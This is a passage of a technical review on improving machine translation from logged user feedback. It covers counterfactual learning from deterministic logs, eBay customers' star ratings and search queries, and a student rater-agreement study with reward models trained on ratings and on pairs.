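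The gain on the third sentence depends entirely on the prediction. If the alternative would really score 0.1, the new system gets worse, and no one could tell from the log. This objective is based on the older doubly robust method, which also uses propensities to correct the model's errors, but that correction is not possible with deterministic logging.

### The simulations

The researchers tested the objectives on two statistical systems. The German-to-English system was trained on parliamentary debates, general web text and news commentary, then adapted to TED talks. The French-to-English system was trained on parliamentary debates, then adapted to news commentary. Each system translated its new material once, 122,000 sentences for the TED talks and 30,000 for the news commentary. A program scored the top translation of each sentence with sentence BLEU, and these scores formed the log.

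The learner then adjusted only the weights of the system's features, twelve for TED and fourteen for news. It started from the old system's weights and calculated probabilities over the 1,000 highest-ranked translations of each sentence. Reweighting needs a reliable average, so the learner processed 10,000 or 30,000 entries per update. The reward model was a random forest, which averaged the predictions of ten decision trees and used the same features as the translation system.

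For comparison, the researchers made a second log for each task by sampling translations from the old system and recording their propensities. The table shows the gains in test BLEU from each log. The unadapted systems scored 22.76 on TED and 25.27 on news.

| Objective | TED, top choice only | TED, sampled | News, top choice only | News, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
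| With reward model (ĉ = 1) | 1.41 | 2.04 | 1.05 | 1.18 |
| With reward model (best ĉ) | 2.02 | 2.09 | 1.13 | 0.95 |
| Tuning on reference translations | 2.82 | | 2.81 | |

The best objective for deterministic logs achieved 72 per cent of the gain from references on TED and 40 per cent on news. Adjusting ĉ helped on TED, where it averaged 1.35. On news ĉ never exceeded 1.14, so the versions with and without the adjustment were nearly the same.

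The reward model helped even though its predictions for individual sentences were poor, missing the true score by an average of 15 BLEU points on TED and 11 on news. But its average prediction over many sentences was within one point of the true average, and learning depends on sums over thousands of entries.

Lawrence's thesis includes a simpler baseline that selects 2,000 translations from the log, either at random or by highest score, and tunes the system on them as if they were references. With deterministic logs, this gained nothing on TED and 0.5 points on news. The TED result is unsurprising because the system already ranked these translations first. The scores therefore contributed something that training on the system's own output could not.

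Learning from stored ratings also took far fewer scores than learning from live ones had. On a similar French-to-English task, the 2015 algorithm had gained 1.26 points from 4.3 million scores. The 2017 learner gained 1.13 points from 30,000, which a person could provide in about 83 hours at ten seconds each. The comparison is rough because the systems were different and the later one also had a language model trained on English news text. But a learner can go through a log as many times as it needs without new ratings.

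Sampled logs gave no clear advantage. The difference between the two kinds of log was statistically significant in only one comparison, on TED with ĉ fixed at 1, where the sampled log was better. Lawrence and colleagues concluded that logging only the top choice is "an acceptable practice". The evidence supports this for these two systems, although the lack of a significant difference does not prove that the logs are equally good. They did not report how often the sampled translation differed from the top choice. If it seldom did, the two logs would have been nearly identical.

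The researchers again used reference translations to decide when to stop learning. A company without references might instead use the log to judge a new system, so the group tested how well a log predicts a new system's BLEU score. They used 10,000 sampled translations, because deterministic logs cannot correct for the old system's choices, and tried to predict the score of the system tuned on references:

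| Estimate | Error on TED (BLEU points) | Error on news |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighted propensity scoring | +4.00 | −7.78 |
| With reward model (ĉ = 1) | +7.98 | +6.63 |
| With reward model (best ĉ) | +6.07 | +0.95 |

The system tuned on references was less than three points better than the old one on the test sets. All but one of the estimation errors were larger than that, so a company could not reliably use such an estimate to judge whether the new system was an improvement. The inaccuracies harmed learning less than evaluation, probably because learning requires only the direction in which to change the weights.

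### Variation between sentences as a substitute for exploration

If learning without exploration can be impossible, the gains from deterministic logs need an explanation. One workaround known before 2017 was to combine logs from several versions of a system, since each version makes different choices. Lawrence and colleagues ruled this out for commercial translation because systems there rarely change.

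They suggested instead that the variety of the sentences provides some of the exploration. The old system translates each sentence only once, but it translates the same word in many sentences. It might translate *Gewitter* as "storm" in a headline and as "thunderstorm" in a weather report, so the log would contain scores for both. The same English word also appears in many translations, some with high scores and some with low scores, from which a learner could work out where the word fits.

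Work in other fields gave this idea some support. An earlier study of online advertising found that a system that always showed its top choice learned better than one that chose at random, as long as it took the user and the page into account. But Lawrence notes in her thesis that this system still did worse than one that explored deliberately. She also cites a proof that always taking the best-looking option can be enough if the inputs vary sufficiently. That proof covers a choice between two options, whereas a translation system chooses among an enormous number of sentences.

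Variation in how the old system translated a word across sentences is weaker evidence than random choice, because its choices depended on the sentence. Suppose it translated *Gewitter* as "thunderstorm" only in short weather reports, which score 0.7 on average with either word, and as "storm" in longer articles, which score 0.4. In the log, "thunderstorm" would have a much higher average score, although the choice of word made no difference. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) describes a way to reduce this bias when a system chooses between two actions. The method compares only cases near the boundary where the old system switched from one action to the other, since those cases are otherwise similar. If the old system always translated *Gewitter* as "storm", no comparison is possible.

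The simulations did not test the explanation directly, for example by reducing the variety of the sentences. The small number of weights may matter more than the words. None of the twelve or fourteen features concerned a particular word, so the learner could not have learned where "thunderstorm" fits. It could learn that longer or more fluent translations tended to score higher, and a log of 30,000 different sentences varies widely in length and fluency. A neural network has millions of parameters and can learn much more specific preferences, so a deterministic log leaves more of its possible choices untested.

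Reweighting was also hard to apply to neural networks. It divides by the sum of the new system's probabilities over the whole log. Every update changes all of those probabilities, and recalculating them takes too much memory. Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence describe a 2018 solution that calculates the sum with an earlier version of the network and reuses it for several updates. Lawrence and Riezler had used it to train a neural network to turn questions about maps into database queries, with ratings from people. For translation, the first test on real users' ratings was a 2018 trial with eBay.

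## 2018: star ratings and search clicks from eBay customers

eBay translates product titles automatically, so that a customer on its Spanish site can read what a seller wrote in English. The company stored these translations together with customers' reactions to them. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, used this log in the first attempt to improve a neural translation system with feedback from real users. Kreutzer ran the experiments as an intern, and eBay supplied the log, the starting system and bilingual annotators who checked the ratings.

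The log held star ratings of translated titles and searches that ended with a click on a translated title. Learning from the star ratings did not improve the translations. Learning from the searches made the system use more of the customers' own words but hardly changed BLEU.

### Five stars for a product title

When a customer held the mouse over a translated title on a product page, the English original appeared with five stars and an instruction to rate the translation. The log contained about 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles translated from English to Spanish. The researchers averaged each title's ratings, but 66 per cent had only one. The rest had a little over four on average.

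Most ratings were high. Kreutzer and colleagues wrote that half of the titles had five stars, although the 40,064 they counted make up 58 per cent of the total.

Nobody told the customers what three or four stars meant, and things other than the translation could have affected their ratings. The researchers mention the product, its picture and the customer's satisfaction with the purchase, and they could not rule out deliberately false ratings. In her thesis, Kreutzer adds the customer's understanding of English. The titles are also mostly strings of keywords, so it is hard to tell what a fluent translation should look like.

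Ratings influenced by things other than translation quality do more harm in a log than in live learning. Customers who dislike a flimsy bicycle lock would mark down every translation of its title equally, which would not mislead a live learner. But the log has only one translation per title, so a low rating for a disliked product looks the same as one for a bad translation. The researchers had only aggregated ratings, so they could not adjust for customers who always rated harshly or leave out careless ones.

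### Checking the ratings

Three bilingual annotators rated 1,000 of the titles again. Unlike the customers, they had detailed instructions. A translation had to contain all the information in the original to earn four stars, and also be fluent and almost free of errors to earn five.

The annotators rarely agreed with each other. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among several raters, was 0.12. It is defined as

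κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where P is the share of pairs of ratings that agree and Pₑ is the share that would agree by chance. Zero means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If the annotators had used all five ratings equally often, chance alone would produce 20 per cent agreement, and a kappa of 0.12 would correspond to about 30 per cent. This is a strict measure for a star scale, because it counts four stars against five as the same disagreement as one against five.

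The annotators' average ratings were also unrelated to the customers' averages, with a rank correlation of −0.05. Disagreement among the annotators would weaken any correlation, even if the customers rated perfectly, but it would not normally reduce the correlation to zero.

Three other annotators had the easier task of marking whether they agreed with each of 2,000 customer ratings. By majority vote, they accepted 42.3 per cent. Their kappa was 0.45, so they agreed with one another much more than the annotators who had to choose a number of stars.

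The annotators mostly accepted high ratings and rejected low ones, which helps to interpret the 42.3 per cent acceptance rate. The sample was "balanced", presumably with equal numbers of titles at each star level, so accepting only the four- and five-star ratings would have meant accepting 40 per cent. In the full log, where most ratings are high, the annotators would probably have accepted a much larger share. But this would not make the ratings more useful for learning, because a customer who always gives five stars is often right but never distinguishes a good translation from a bad one.

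The researchers published two examples:

| English title | Customers' average | Annotators' average | Verdict on the customers' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car charger and voltage tester for iPhone (shortened here) | 4.56 | 4.33 | Correct |
| Bean bush three colours: yellow Berggold, purple King and green Top Crop | 1.00 | 4.66 | Incorrect |

The second example doesn't clearly favour the annotators. The Spanish title leaves "Bean Bush" in English and moves "King" from the purple bean to the green one, making it "Top Crop King". One star is harsh, but a rating near five seems too high, since the instructions required all the information to be correct.

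Nguyen and colleagues simulated generous raters in 2017 and found that they barely slowed learning, because they never ranked a worse translation above a better one. eBay customers also gave generous ratings, but the annotators found no sign that higher-rated translations were better.

### Learning directly from the stars

eBay's production system had translated the rated titles. The learner was a different system, a recurrent neural network that the researchers had trained on 2.7 million sentence pairs from public sources, such as parliamentary debates and film subtitles. It had never seen a product title in training, and it scored 28.38 BLEU on a test set of 1,000 titles.

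The researchers used two of the off-policy methods from 2017: reweighting, and combining logged scores with a reward model. They reweighted within batches of 30 titles instead of over the whole log, and subtracted the running average of the ratings from each rating.

As a control, they shuffled the ratings so that each translation received another translation's rating. They also ran a simulation with 62,162 product titles that had reference translations. The starting system translated the titles, and a program rated the translations with sentence BLEU.

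| Training | Customer ratings: BLEU | TER | Simulated ratings: BLEU | TER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.38 | 57.58 | 28.38 | 57.58 |
| Reweighting | 28.19 | 57.80 | 30.19 | 56.28 |
| Reweighting, ratings shuffled | 28.19 | 57.64 | 28.20 | 57.89 |
| With a reward model | 28.41 | 64.25 | 31.11 | 55.05 |

With customer ratings, reweighting gave the same BLEU score whether or not the ratings were shuffled among the translations. Heidelberg University's course slides, *Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2019), summarize the experiment as "learning impossible". With simulated ratings, shuffling removed the whole gain, so the method can learn when the ratings reflect quality.

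The two halves of the table are not perfectly comparable, because the logs differ in more than their ratings. In the simulation, the learner adjusted the probabilities of its own translations. With customer ratings, it had to learn from another system's translations, some of which it would hardly ever have produced. Even if those translations had been rated perfectly, it might have learned less from them than it did in the simulation. Still, given the annotators' checks, the ratings are the most likely cause of the failure.

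Even accurate ratings did not always improve a neural system. The researchers repeated the 2017 French-to-English news simulation, in which a statistical system had gained about one BLEU point with either method. The neural system started at 27.55 BLEU. Reweighting left it at 27.54, a reward model added 0.65 points, and training on reference translations raised it to 32.48.

### A reward model that overrated bad translations

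The reward model was a convolutional network, a type of neural network that looks for patterns in short stretches of text. The researchers trained it on 62,470 rated titles and tested it on the other 6,942. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.12 with the customers' ratings. A model of the same type trained on simulated ratings reached 0.88.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the predictions for single titles missed the customers' ratings by 0.32 on average, but the average prediction was within 0.007 of the average rating. The 2017 reward model was also inaccurate on single sentences and accurate on average, and it helped its translation system learn. The eBay result shows that accuracy on average is not enough, because a model that predicts the average rating for every title has no error on average but gives a learner no basis for preferring one translation to another. Kreutzer and colleagues explain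 that a model trained to minimise squared error tends to predict values near the average, which does not suit ratings that cluster at five stars.

The researchers also used the reward model to estimate what customers would have thought of each new system's translations. The starting system had an estimated reward of 53.93. The system trained with the reward model gained 1.49 points, but its BLEU score stayed flat. Its TER rose from 57.58 to 64.25, so its translations needed about seven more edits per hundred reference words to match the reference.

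Kreutzer and colleagues found that the reward model greatly overestimated the quality of translations with serious faults. A likely reason is that it had trained only on the output of eBay's production system, most of which had high ratings. This data contained few badly broken titles, so the model had no basis for giving them low scores. The translation system, however, sampled its own translations during training and could produce broken titles that the reward model scored highly. The researchers concluded that optimising this signal directly is not desirable. *AlpacaFarm* measured the same kind of problem in language models five years later.

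### Treating logged translations as references

The researchers then tried a simpler method, which they call bandit-to-supervised conversion. It uses the ratings only to select which logged translations to keep, then trains the new system on those with good ratings as if they were reference translations.

They trained the system on these substitute references in two ways. One was the ordinary method. The other added minimum risk training, which lets the system learn from several of its own translations at once. For each title x, the system samples five translations, and a program scores each one by its sentence BLEU against the logged translation. Training increases the weighted average of these scores,

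Σ_ỹ q(ỹ | x) Δ(ỹ), with q(ỹ | x) = p_θ(ỹ | x)^α / Σ_y′ p_θ(y′ | x)^α

where Δ(ỹ) is the score of translation ỹ, p_θ is the system's probability, and both sums run over the sampled translations.

Suppose the logged translation is "heavy thunderstorm over the capital" and the system samples the three headlines from the earlier examples, with scores of 0.16, 1 and 0.04. With the same probabilities as before and α = 1, the weighted average is 0.31. A single update makes "heavy thunderstorm" more likely and the other two less likely, because their scores are below the average. The original bandit algorithm would have needed several rounds to learn this, each with a new rating.

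The exponent α evens out the probabilities, which can differ enormously between whole sentences. With α = 0.05, a translation that is 100,000 times as likely as another counts only 1.8 times as much. The researchers gave α as 0.05 in their main text and 0.005 in an appendix, so it is unclear which they used. They kept the ordinary training objective in the mixture to stabilise learning, and gave two values for its weight, 0.5 and 0.05.

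Both ways of training produced large gains:

| Training on logged translations | BLEU | TER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.38 | 57.58 |
| Ordinary training, all titles | 31.98 | 51.08 |
| With minimum risk training, all titles | 34.47 | 47.97 |
| With minimum risk training, five-star titles only | 34.35 | 47.99 |
| With minimum risk training, random subset of the same size | 34.16 | 48.12 |

Training on the five-star titles scored only 0.19 points higher than training on a random selection, and the differences between the last three rows are not statistically significant. The gap should have been larger if the stars had identified better translations. Using every title, including those with one star, gave the highest score. The system therefore improved because it trained on translations of product titles, regardless of how customers had rated them.

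The test has limited power to detect a small effect because 55 per cent of the randomly selected titles also had five stars, which made the two sets of training data similar. Training on only the titles with low ratings would have given a clearer comparison, but the researchers did not report doing this. Still, a possible benefit of 0.19 points is small compared with the six points that the system gained without using the ratings.

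The logged translations were nearly as good for training as references. In the simulation, the same combination of methods reached 34.79 when trained on reference translations of 62,162 titles. Kreutzer and colleagues compare the effect to that of back-translation, in which a machine translation system creates extra training pairs from untranslated text. The learner had no earlier training on product titles, and it could use the log to imitate a system that already translated them. By contrast, the statistical systems in Lawrence's thesis gained little or nothing from training on their own top translations.

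### Search queries as feedback

The second kind of feedback came from eBay's search function. When a customer types a query in Spanish, eBay translates it into English, searches for matching products, and shows the customer their titles translated into Spanish. Each time a customer clicked on a title, eBay stored the query, its English translation, the original title and the translated title.

The researchers removed cases where the translated query was the same as the original, and cases where more than 90 per cent of the translated query's words were missing from the English title. They did this to exclude errors by the search engine or the query translator. The remaining 164,065 examples were 15 per cent of the original collection, and more than twice the number of titles with star ratings.

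A click on its own is a poor measure of a translation's quality, since a customer may click because of the price or the picture. Search engine researchers face the same problem. *Leverage Implicit Feedback for Context-aware Product Search* (2019) cites earlier research finding that clicks are informative but biased, and describes models that account for users reading a list of results from the top. The eBay researchers used clicks only to select titles. They based the reward on the words of the query, assuming that customers who search for a product in their own words will be satisfied with a title that contains those words.

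Suppose an English-speaking reader searches for "thunderstorm capital" and clicks on an article whose headline the system has translated as "heavy storm over the capital". The headline contains one of the two query words, so its reward is 0.5. With "thunderstorm" in place of "heavy storm", the reward would be 1. Unlike a star rating, the query shows which word is missing. A customer's query is in effect a small piece of a reference translation, written unintentionally.

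In the researchers' example, a customer searched for *candado bicicleta*, "bicycle lock". eBay translated *candado*, a padlock, as "lock" and found a bicycle alarm with "Lock" in its English title. It then translated "Lock" into Spanish as *cerradura*, the kind of lock fitted to a door. The reward is higher for a translation that uses the customer's own word, *candado*.

The study gives this example a reward of 0.5, which is the share of the query's words that appear in the title. The printed formula gives a different result:

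recall(y, q) = (1/T) Σ_t match(y_t, q)

Here match is 1 if the title word y_t occurs in the query q and 0 otherwise, and T is the number of words in the title. The Spanish title has sixteen words, two of which are *bicicleta*, so the formula gives 2/16, or 0.125. In her thesis, Kreutzer divides by the length of the query instead, which gives 2/2, or 1, because *bicicleta* still counts twice. Dividing by the query length gives 0.5 only if each query word is counted once. This definition also fits the rest of the data, in which 61,965 titles had a reward of 1. Under the printed formula, those titles would have to consist entirely of words from the query.

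### Why the word reward cannot work alone

For training, the researchers gave each word of a sampled translation its own reward, so that the update could distinguish *candado* from *cerradura*. A word earned 1 if it matched the query and 0 if it did not. The reward for the whole translation multiplied these values by the system's probabilities for the words:

Π_t [ q(ỹ_t | x, ỹ_<t) × match(ỹ_t, query) ]

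A single word outside the query makes the product zero. In the headline example, "heavy thunderstorm over the capital" gets no reward because of "heavy", "over" and "the", while "thunderstorm capital" gets a positive one. A system that maximised only this reward would repeat the query and leave out the rest of the title. Taken literally, the formula would give almost no complete title any reward, so the researchers' software may have combined the words differently. But averaging the values over the words would also favour the two-word version, which would score 1 against 0.4 for the full headline.

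The researchers therefore combined the word reward with ordinary training on the logged translations. Ordinary training encourages the system to produce complete titles, and the word reward makes it more likely to use the customer's words in them.

They also relaxed the rule for a match, because customers make typing errors and the network builds words from fragments. A word matched a query word if their edit distance, the number of letter changes needed to turn one into the other, was below three or below 30 per cent of the word's length, whichever limit was larger. This tolerates most typing errors, but the rule as printed also makes any two-letter word match any other two-letter word, such as *de* ("of") and "TV".

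### How much the queries contributed

The table shows results for systems trained on the clicked titles. Query recall is the reward averaged over a separate test set of 2,000 searches.

| System | BLEU | TER | Query recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting system | 28.38 | 57.58 | 45.96 |
| Ordinary training | 31.89 | 51.35 | – |
| With minimum risk training, BLEU as reward | 34.39 | 47.94 | 63.21 |
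| With minimum risk training, query words as reward | 34.52 | 46.91 | 68.12 |
| Production system (the logged translations) | – | – | 65.33 |

The system in the fourth row scores 6.14 BLEU points above the starting system, but scoring samples against the logged translations, without the queries, gave 6.01 of those points. The query words added 0.13. The researchers report this difference as statistically significant, but it is very small, and they ran each experiment only twice. TER improved by a further 1.03 points.

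The effect on query recall was larger. Training on the logged translations raised it by 17.25 points, and the query words added another 4.91. Kreutzer and colleagues write that the total improvement over the starting system was 12 points, but their table shows 22 (from 45.96 to 68.12), so the 12 is probably a misprint.

The system that learned from query words reached a recall of 68.12, against 65.33 for the production system's translations, which customers had seen. This is the best evidence that it learned something new from the queries, because a system that only imitates the log can be expected to come close to the production system without passing it. The two systems that only imitated the log reached 62.92 (on the star-rated titles) and 63.21. eBay would have gained little from a copy of the system it already had, but might have gained from a system that matched its customers' vocabulary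 better.

The 164,065 clicked titles gave a BLEU score of 34.39, no higher than the 34.47 from the 69,412 rated titles. Selecting only the clicked titles that contained every query word gave 34.17, compared with 34.13 for a random selection of the same size. Filtering by query was as ineffective as filtering by star rating. The queries helped only when they were used to mark which words the system should prefer.

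In one of the study's examples, the title of a surgical drill, the starting system translated "drill" as *perforadora* and "attachment" as *adjuntos*, a word for files attached to an email. The system trained on query words used *taladro* and *accesorio*, which also appear in one of the two reference translations. For a set of makeup brushes, it used the customers' word *brochas*, where the starting system had produced *galletas*, "biscuits".

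The new system also made errors where the queries provided no guidance. In the same title, it translated "foundation" (the makeup) as *fundación*, a charitable foundation, although the production system had used the correct *base*. Another title described plastic shoe boxes for men and women. The customer had searched for *cajas plasticas para zapatos*, "plastic boxes for shoes". The new system learned to use *para* but left out the reference to women, and the word reward did not penalise the omission because the query did not mention women.

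Another weakness of the evidence for the word reward is that the system trained on almost the same quantity as query recall, so higher recall does not establish that customers would prefer the new titles. The researchers did not ask anyone to compare the titles. They also did not repeat the training with shuffled queries, the control that had revealed the problem with the star ratings. That control would show how much of the improvement depends on what each customer searched for, and how much comes from a general preference for words that are common in searches.

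### Offline learning and production use

The researchers trained the new systems offline, using feedback from a live website. They evaluated these systems on stored titles and searches, and reported no trial in which customers saw the output. They planned to move to production by regularly updating the translation system with batches of user data, especially to improve translations of ambiguous and rare terms.

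There is no public evidence in this work that eBay used customer ratings to improve its translation system. Kreutzer wrote in 2020 that companies such as eBay and Facebook collected ratings, but that it was not clear whether or how they used them to improve their systems, and that companies often use such feedback for evaluation or market research instead. By then, eBay had switched off its rating feature. The commercial systems that learned from people were mainly tools for professional translators, such as MateCat and Lilt, which adapt to the translators' corrections.

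The researchers' later work moved away from star ratings by anonymous customers. At eBay, Petrushkov, Khadivi and Matusov simulated users who highlight the correct part of a translation (*Learning from Chunk-based Feedback in Neural Machine Translation*, 2018). In a 2019 Heidelberg University blog post, *The Real Challenge of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, Stefan Riezler argues that too little research had examined which kind of human judgment is easiest to learn from. His group had begun to study this in 2018 with a few paid raters, whose individual habits it could measure.

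## 2018: how reliable raters are, and a reward model trained on 800 rated translations

Anonymous customers had rated eBay's titles with almost no guidance, so the failure to learn from their star ratings did not show whether more careful ratings would work better. Kreutzer and colleagues therefore ran a controlled study at Heidelberg University with thirty bilingual students. Sixteen rated German-to-English translations on a scale from 1 to 5, and the other fourteen chose the better of two translations. The researchers measured how well the students agreed, trained a reward model on each kind of rating, and used these models to adapt a neural translation system to TED talks.

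Single ratings were unreliable, both on the scale and in pairs. Even so, the reward model trained on the scale ratings helped raise the system's score from 27.0 to 28.1 BLEU. It is uncertain how much of this gain came from the students' ratings, because the reward model was also trained on 90,000 translations that a program had scored against references.

### The rating tasks

The translations came from a general system trained on 5.9 million sentence pairs and from the same system after further training on TED talks with references. The researchers dropped sentences that both systems translated identically and kept those with references of 20 to 40 words. To get translations of different quality, they then chose 400 pairs that were close in length but far apart in chrF, a score that measures how many short runs of letters a translation shares with the reference.

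The sixteen students on the scale rated the 800 translations one at a time, from "very bad" to "very good". The other fourteen chose the better translation in each of the 400 pairs or answered that they had no preference. All of them could read the German original, but nobody saw a reference translation, because a user of a translation service would not have one. The instructions were two sentences long.

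To test whether the students were consistent, the researchers showed them 200 of the translations (100 of the pairs) twice, in different parts of the questionnaire. Including these repeats, there were 1,000 ratings per student on the scale and 500 choices in the pairwise task. Heidelberg University published the ratings as *HumanMT*, with a separate column for each student, so other researchers can study individual habits, which eBay's aggregated ratings did not allow.

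### Krippendorff's alpha

The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement among raters with the disagreement that chance would produce. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd* (2025) explains its range: 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and negative values mean that raters disagree systematically. The formula is

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

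For ratings on a scale, the observed disagreement D_o is the average squared difference between two ratings of the same translation. The expected disagreement D_e is the average squared difference between any two ratings in the collection. Four stars against five therefore counts as a much smaller disagreement than one star against five. The kappa statistic used for the eBay annotators treated both alike. For the pairwise ratings, the researchers used a version of alpha for ordered answers, with "no preference" in the middle.

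Suppose a harsh and a generous student rate four translations of the German headline from the earlier sections:

| Translation | Harsh student | Generous student | Harsh, standardised | Generous, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| heavy thunderstorm over the harbour | 1 | 3 | −0.82 | −1.41 |
| violent storm above the capital | 1 | 4 | −0.82 | 0 |
| heavy storm over the capital | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
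| heavy thunderstorm over the capital | 4 | 5 | 1.63 | 1.41 |

The students never contradict each other about which translation is better. But their ratings differ by 2, 3, 2 and 1 points, so the average squared difference is 4.5. The average squared difference over all pairs of the eight ratings is 4.57, so alpha is 1 − 4.5/4.57, or 0.02, which is hardly better than chance.

Standardising removes this difference in strictness. It subtracts a student's average rating from each of that student's ratings and divides the result by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the ratings spread. The harsh student has an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.22, and the generous one has an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.71. The last two columns of the table show the results, known as z-scores. Their average squared difference is 0.27, against 2.29 for any two ratings, and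 alpha rises to 0.88. (In her thesis, Kreutzer calls the standardised ratings z-scores, but the formula she prints only subtracts the average. In this example, that alone would give 0.78.)

Standardising is safe only if the raters judged comparable material. The Heidelberg students all rated the same translations, so a low average must come from the student. If two raters see different translations, the one with the worse set looks harsher, and standardising erases a real difference in quality. Standardising also does not always increase agreement. *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.79 for raw ratings of translation quality and 0.51 after standardising. The method is also useless for a customer who has rated only one title.

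### Scale against pairs

The table shows the agreement between students and the average agreement of students with their own earlier answers on the repeated items.

| Ratings | Between students | With themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Scale, as given | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Scale, standardised | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Scale, standardised, 8 most consistent students | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Scale, standardised, most disputed translations removed | 0.32 | 0.38 |
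| Pairs, as given | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Pairs, 5 most consistent students | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| Pairs, most disputed pairs removed | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Pairs derived from the scale ratings | 0.26 | 0.28 |

These values are low by the usual standards. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data* (2026) gives Krippendorff's recommended cut-offs: 0.80 or more is reliable, 0.67 to 0.79 allows tentative conclusions, and anything lower is unreliable. But ratings of translations rarely reach these levels. *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity* (2018) reports that kappa is typically about 0.3 for comparisons between machine translations.

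Before any filtering, the scale ratings and the pairwise judgements were equally reliable between students. The researchers also calculated alpha for every pair of students (120 on the scale and 91 in the pairwise task) and tested whether the averages differed. The only significant difference was between the scale ratings before and after standardising. That result is somewhat less certain than the test suggests, because the test treats the 120 values as independent although each student appears in fifteen of them.

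Students who compared pairs of translations were more consistent with themselves than students who rated one translation at a time (0.51 against 0.40), perhaps because seeing two translations side by side draws attention to their differences. However, students varied so much that this gap could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.16), and Kreutzer concluded that only a larger study could settle whether it was real.

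Dropping inconsistent students raised agreement between raters more than anything else. The researchers removed everyone whose agreement with themselves fell below a threshold of 0.49 for the scale and 0.66 for the pairs. This makes sense, because students who contradict themselves can't agree reliably with others. But the filter would also keep some poor raters, such as a student who gave five points to every fluent translation regardless of the German source. The rise in agreement from removing the most disputed translations is weaker evidence, because taking out disagreements must raise agreement.

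In their 2020 overview of offline learning, Kreutzer and colleagues cited the filtered values, 0.51 and 0.39, as evidence against the common assumption that people find pairs easier to judge. The two values are hard to compare because the first comes from half of the students who used the scale and the second from about a third of those who judged pairs, selected with a different threshold. The unfiltered values support a more modest conclusion, that the students agreed no better on pairs than on the scale.

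One advantage of the scale is that researchers can correct for each rater's strictness. The study had no similar correction for pairs, although raters also differ in how they compare translations. In one task in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity*, one rater never declared a tie, while another declared one for 15 of the 50 items.

### What the students found hard

The students also rated the difficulty of their task from 1 (very difficult) to 10 (very easy). Comparing pairs felt slightly easier, with a score of 5.7 against 4.8 for rating single translations. Students who gave single ratings had trouble weighing different kinds of error against each other and judging long sentences with one small but serious mistake. Students who compared pairs had trouble when the two translations were similar or equally bad.

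The ratings show the same difficulties. One system translated two German sentences as "Find out how you would survive", leaving out the second, which said that most players had kept the habits they learned in a game. This was one of the translations students disagreed about most. Its standardised ratings had a standard deviation of 1.31, compared with 0.46 for a sentence about defibrillators in which the system had wrongly added the word "abalone". People agree more easily on how to rate an obvious error than on how much an omission should lower a rating.

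In one pair, all fourteen students preferred "multicellular communities" to "multi-tent communities". In another, the choice was between plans that "offered the people something between two to 59 different funds" and plans that "offered people anything between two to 59 different funds", and the published average and spread correspond to a split of eight to six. Forcing raters to choose between sentences this similar gives a nearly random result.

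Kreutzer's thesis gives an example where comparing translations helped. The general system translated only the opening of a passage, as "I have a plan for it", while the adapted system translated all of it. Students who compared the two favoured the complete version much more strongly than the single ratings suggested, probably because the short one looks acceptable until the reader sees what is missing.

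She also estimated how strongly students preferred the adapted system's translations, with −1 for always choosing the general system and 1 for always choosing the adapted one. The estimate was 0.03, so the students hardly preferred the adapted system, although it scored 34.3 BLEU on TED talks, compared with 27.0 for the general one. In one sentence about the composer, the adapted system mistook the name *Bach* for the German word for "stream" and wrote that "the stream would have been thrilled" by modern pianos. The students preferred the general system's "bach". The researchers had picked the test sentences for unusually large differences in chrF, so they do not represent TED talks in general. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that people notice every gain in BLEU.

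### A reward model from scores or from pairs

Students cannot rate every translation that a system tries during training, so the researchers trained a reward model that takes a German sentence and a translation and predicts the rating as a single number. A recurrent network processes both texts, then filters detect patterns in runs of two to fifteen word fragments, and a final layer combines the 700 features from the filters.

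To train it on the scale ratings, the researchers standardised each student's ratings, averaged them for each translation, and stretched the averages to run from 0 to 1. If the four headline translations were the whole collection, their targets would be 0, 0.27, 0.42 and 1. Training minimises the average squared difference between the model's prediction r̂ and the target r:

L = (1/n) Σ_i (r(y_i) − r̂(y_i))²

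The pairs give no number to predict, only a preference. The researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that turns hidden scores into probabilities of winning a comparison. If the reward model gives translation y¹ the score r̂(y¹) and translation y² the score r̂(y²), the predicted probability that a student prefers y¹ is

P(y¹ ≻ y²) = exp(r̂(y¹)) / (exp(r̂(y¹)) + exp(r̂(y²)))

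Training then brings this probability close to Q, the share of students who preferred each translation, by minimising

L = −(1/n) Σ_i [ Q(y_i¹ ≻ y_i²) log P(y_i¹ ≻ y_i²) + Q(y_i² ≻ y_i¹) log P(y_i² ≻ y_i¹) ]

Suppose ten of the fourteen students prefer "heavy thunderstorm over the capital" to "heavy storm over the capital". The loss is lowest when the model predicts 10/14, or 0.71, so the first score must be higher than the second by log(10/4), or 0.92. Scores of 0.92 and 0 satisfy this, and so do 5.92 and 5, because only the difference between the scores affects the loss.

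This is a disadvantage when the scores become rewards. Training on pairs doesn't penalize the reward model for giving all translations of one sentence high scores and all translations of another low ones. But the translation system learns by comparing each reward with a running average over many sentences, so it could be encouraged to produce a bad translation of the first sentence and discouraged from producing a good one of the second. Likewise, when a student has no preference between two translations, the researchers cannot tell whether both are excellent or both are terrible.

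Eight hundred translations are far too few to train such a network from scratch, so the researchers added auxiliary data that required no raters. The general system translated 10,000 sentences from its own training material, producing nine candidates for each, and a program scored the 90,000 translations by sentence BLEU against their references. Each training batch came from this auxiliary data with a probability of 0.8, and otherwise from the human ratings. For the pairwise version, the program compared the BLEU scores of two translations of the same sentence.

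### Weak predictions

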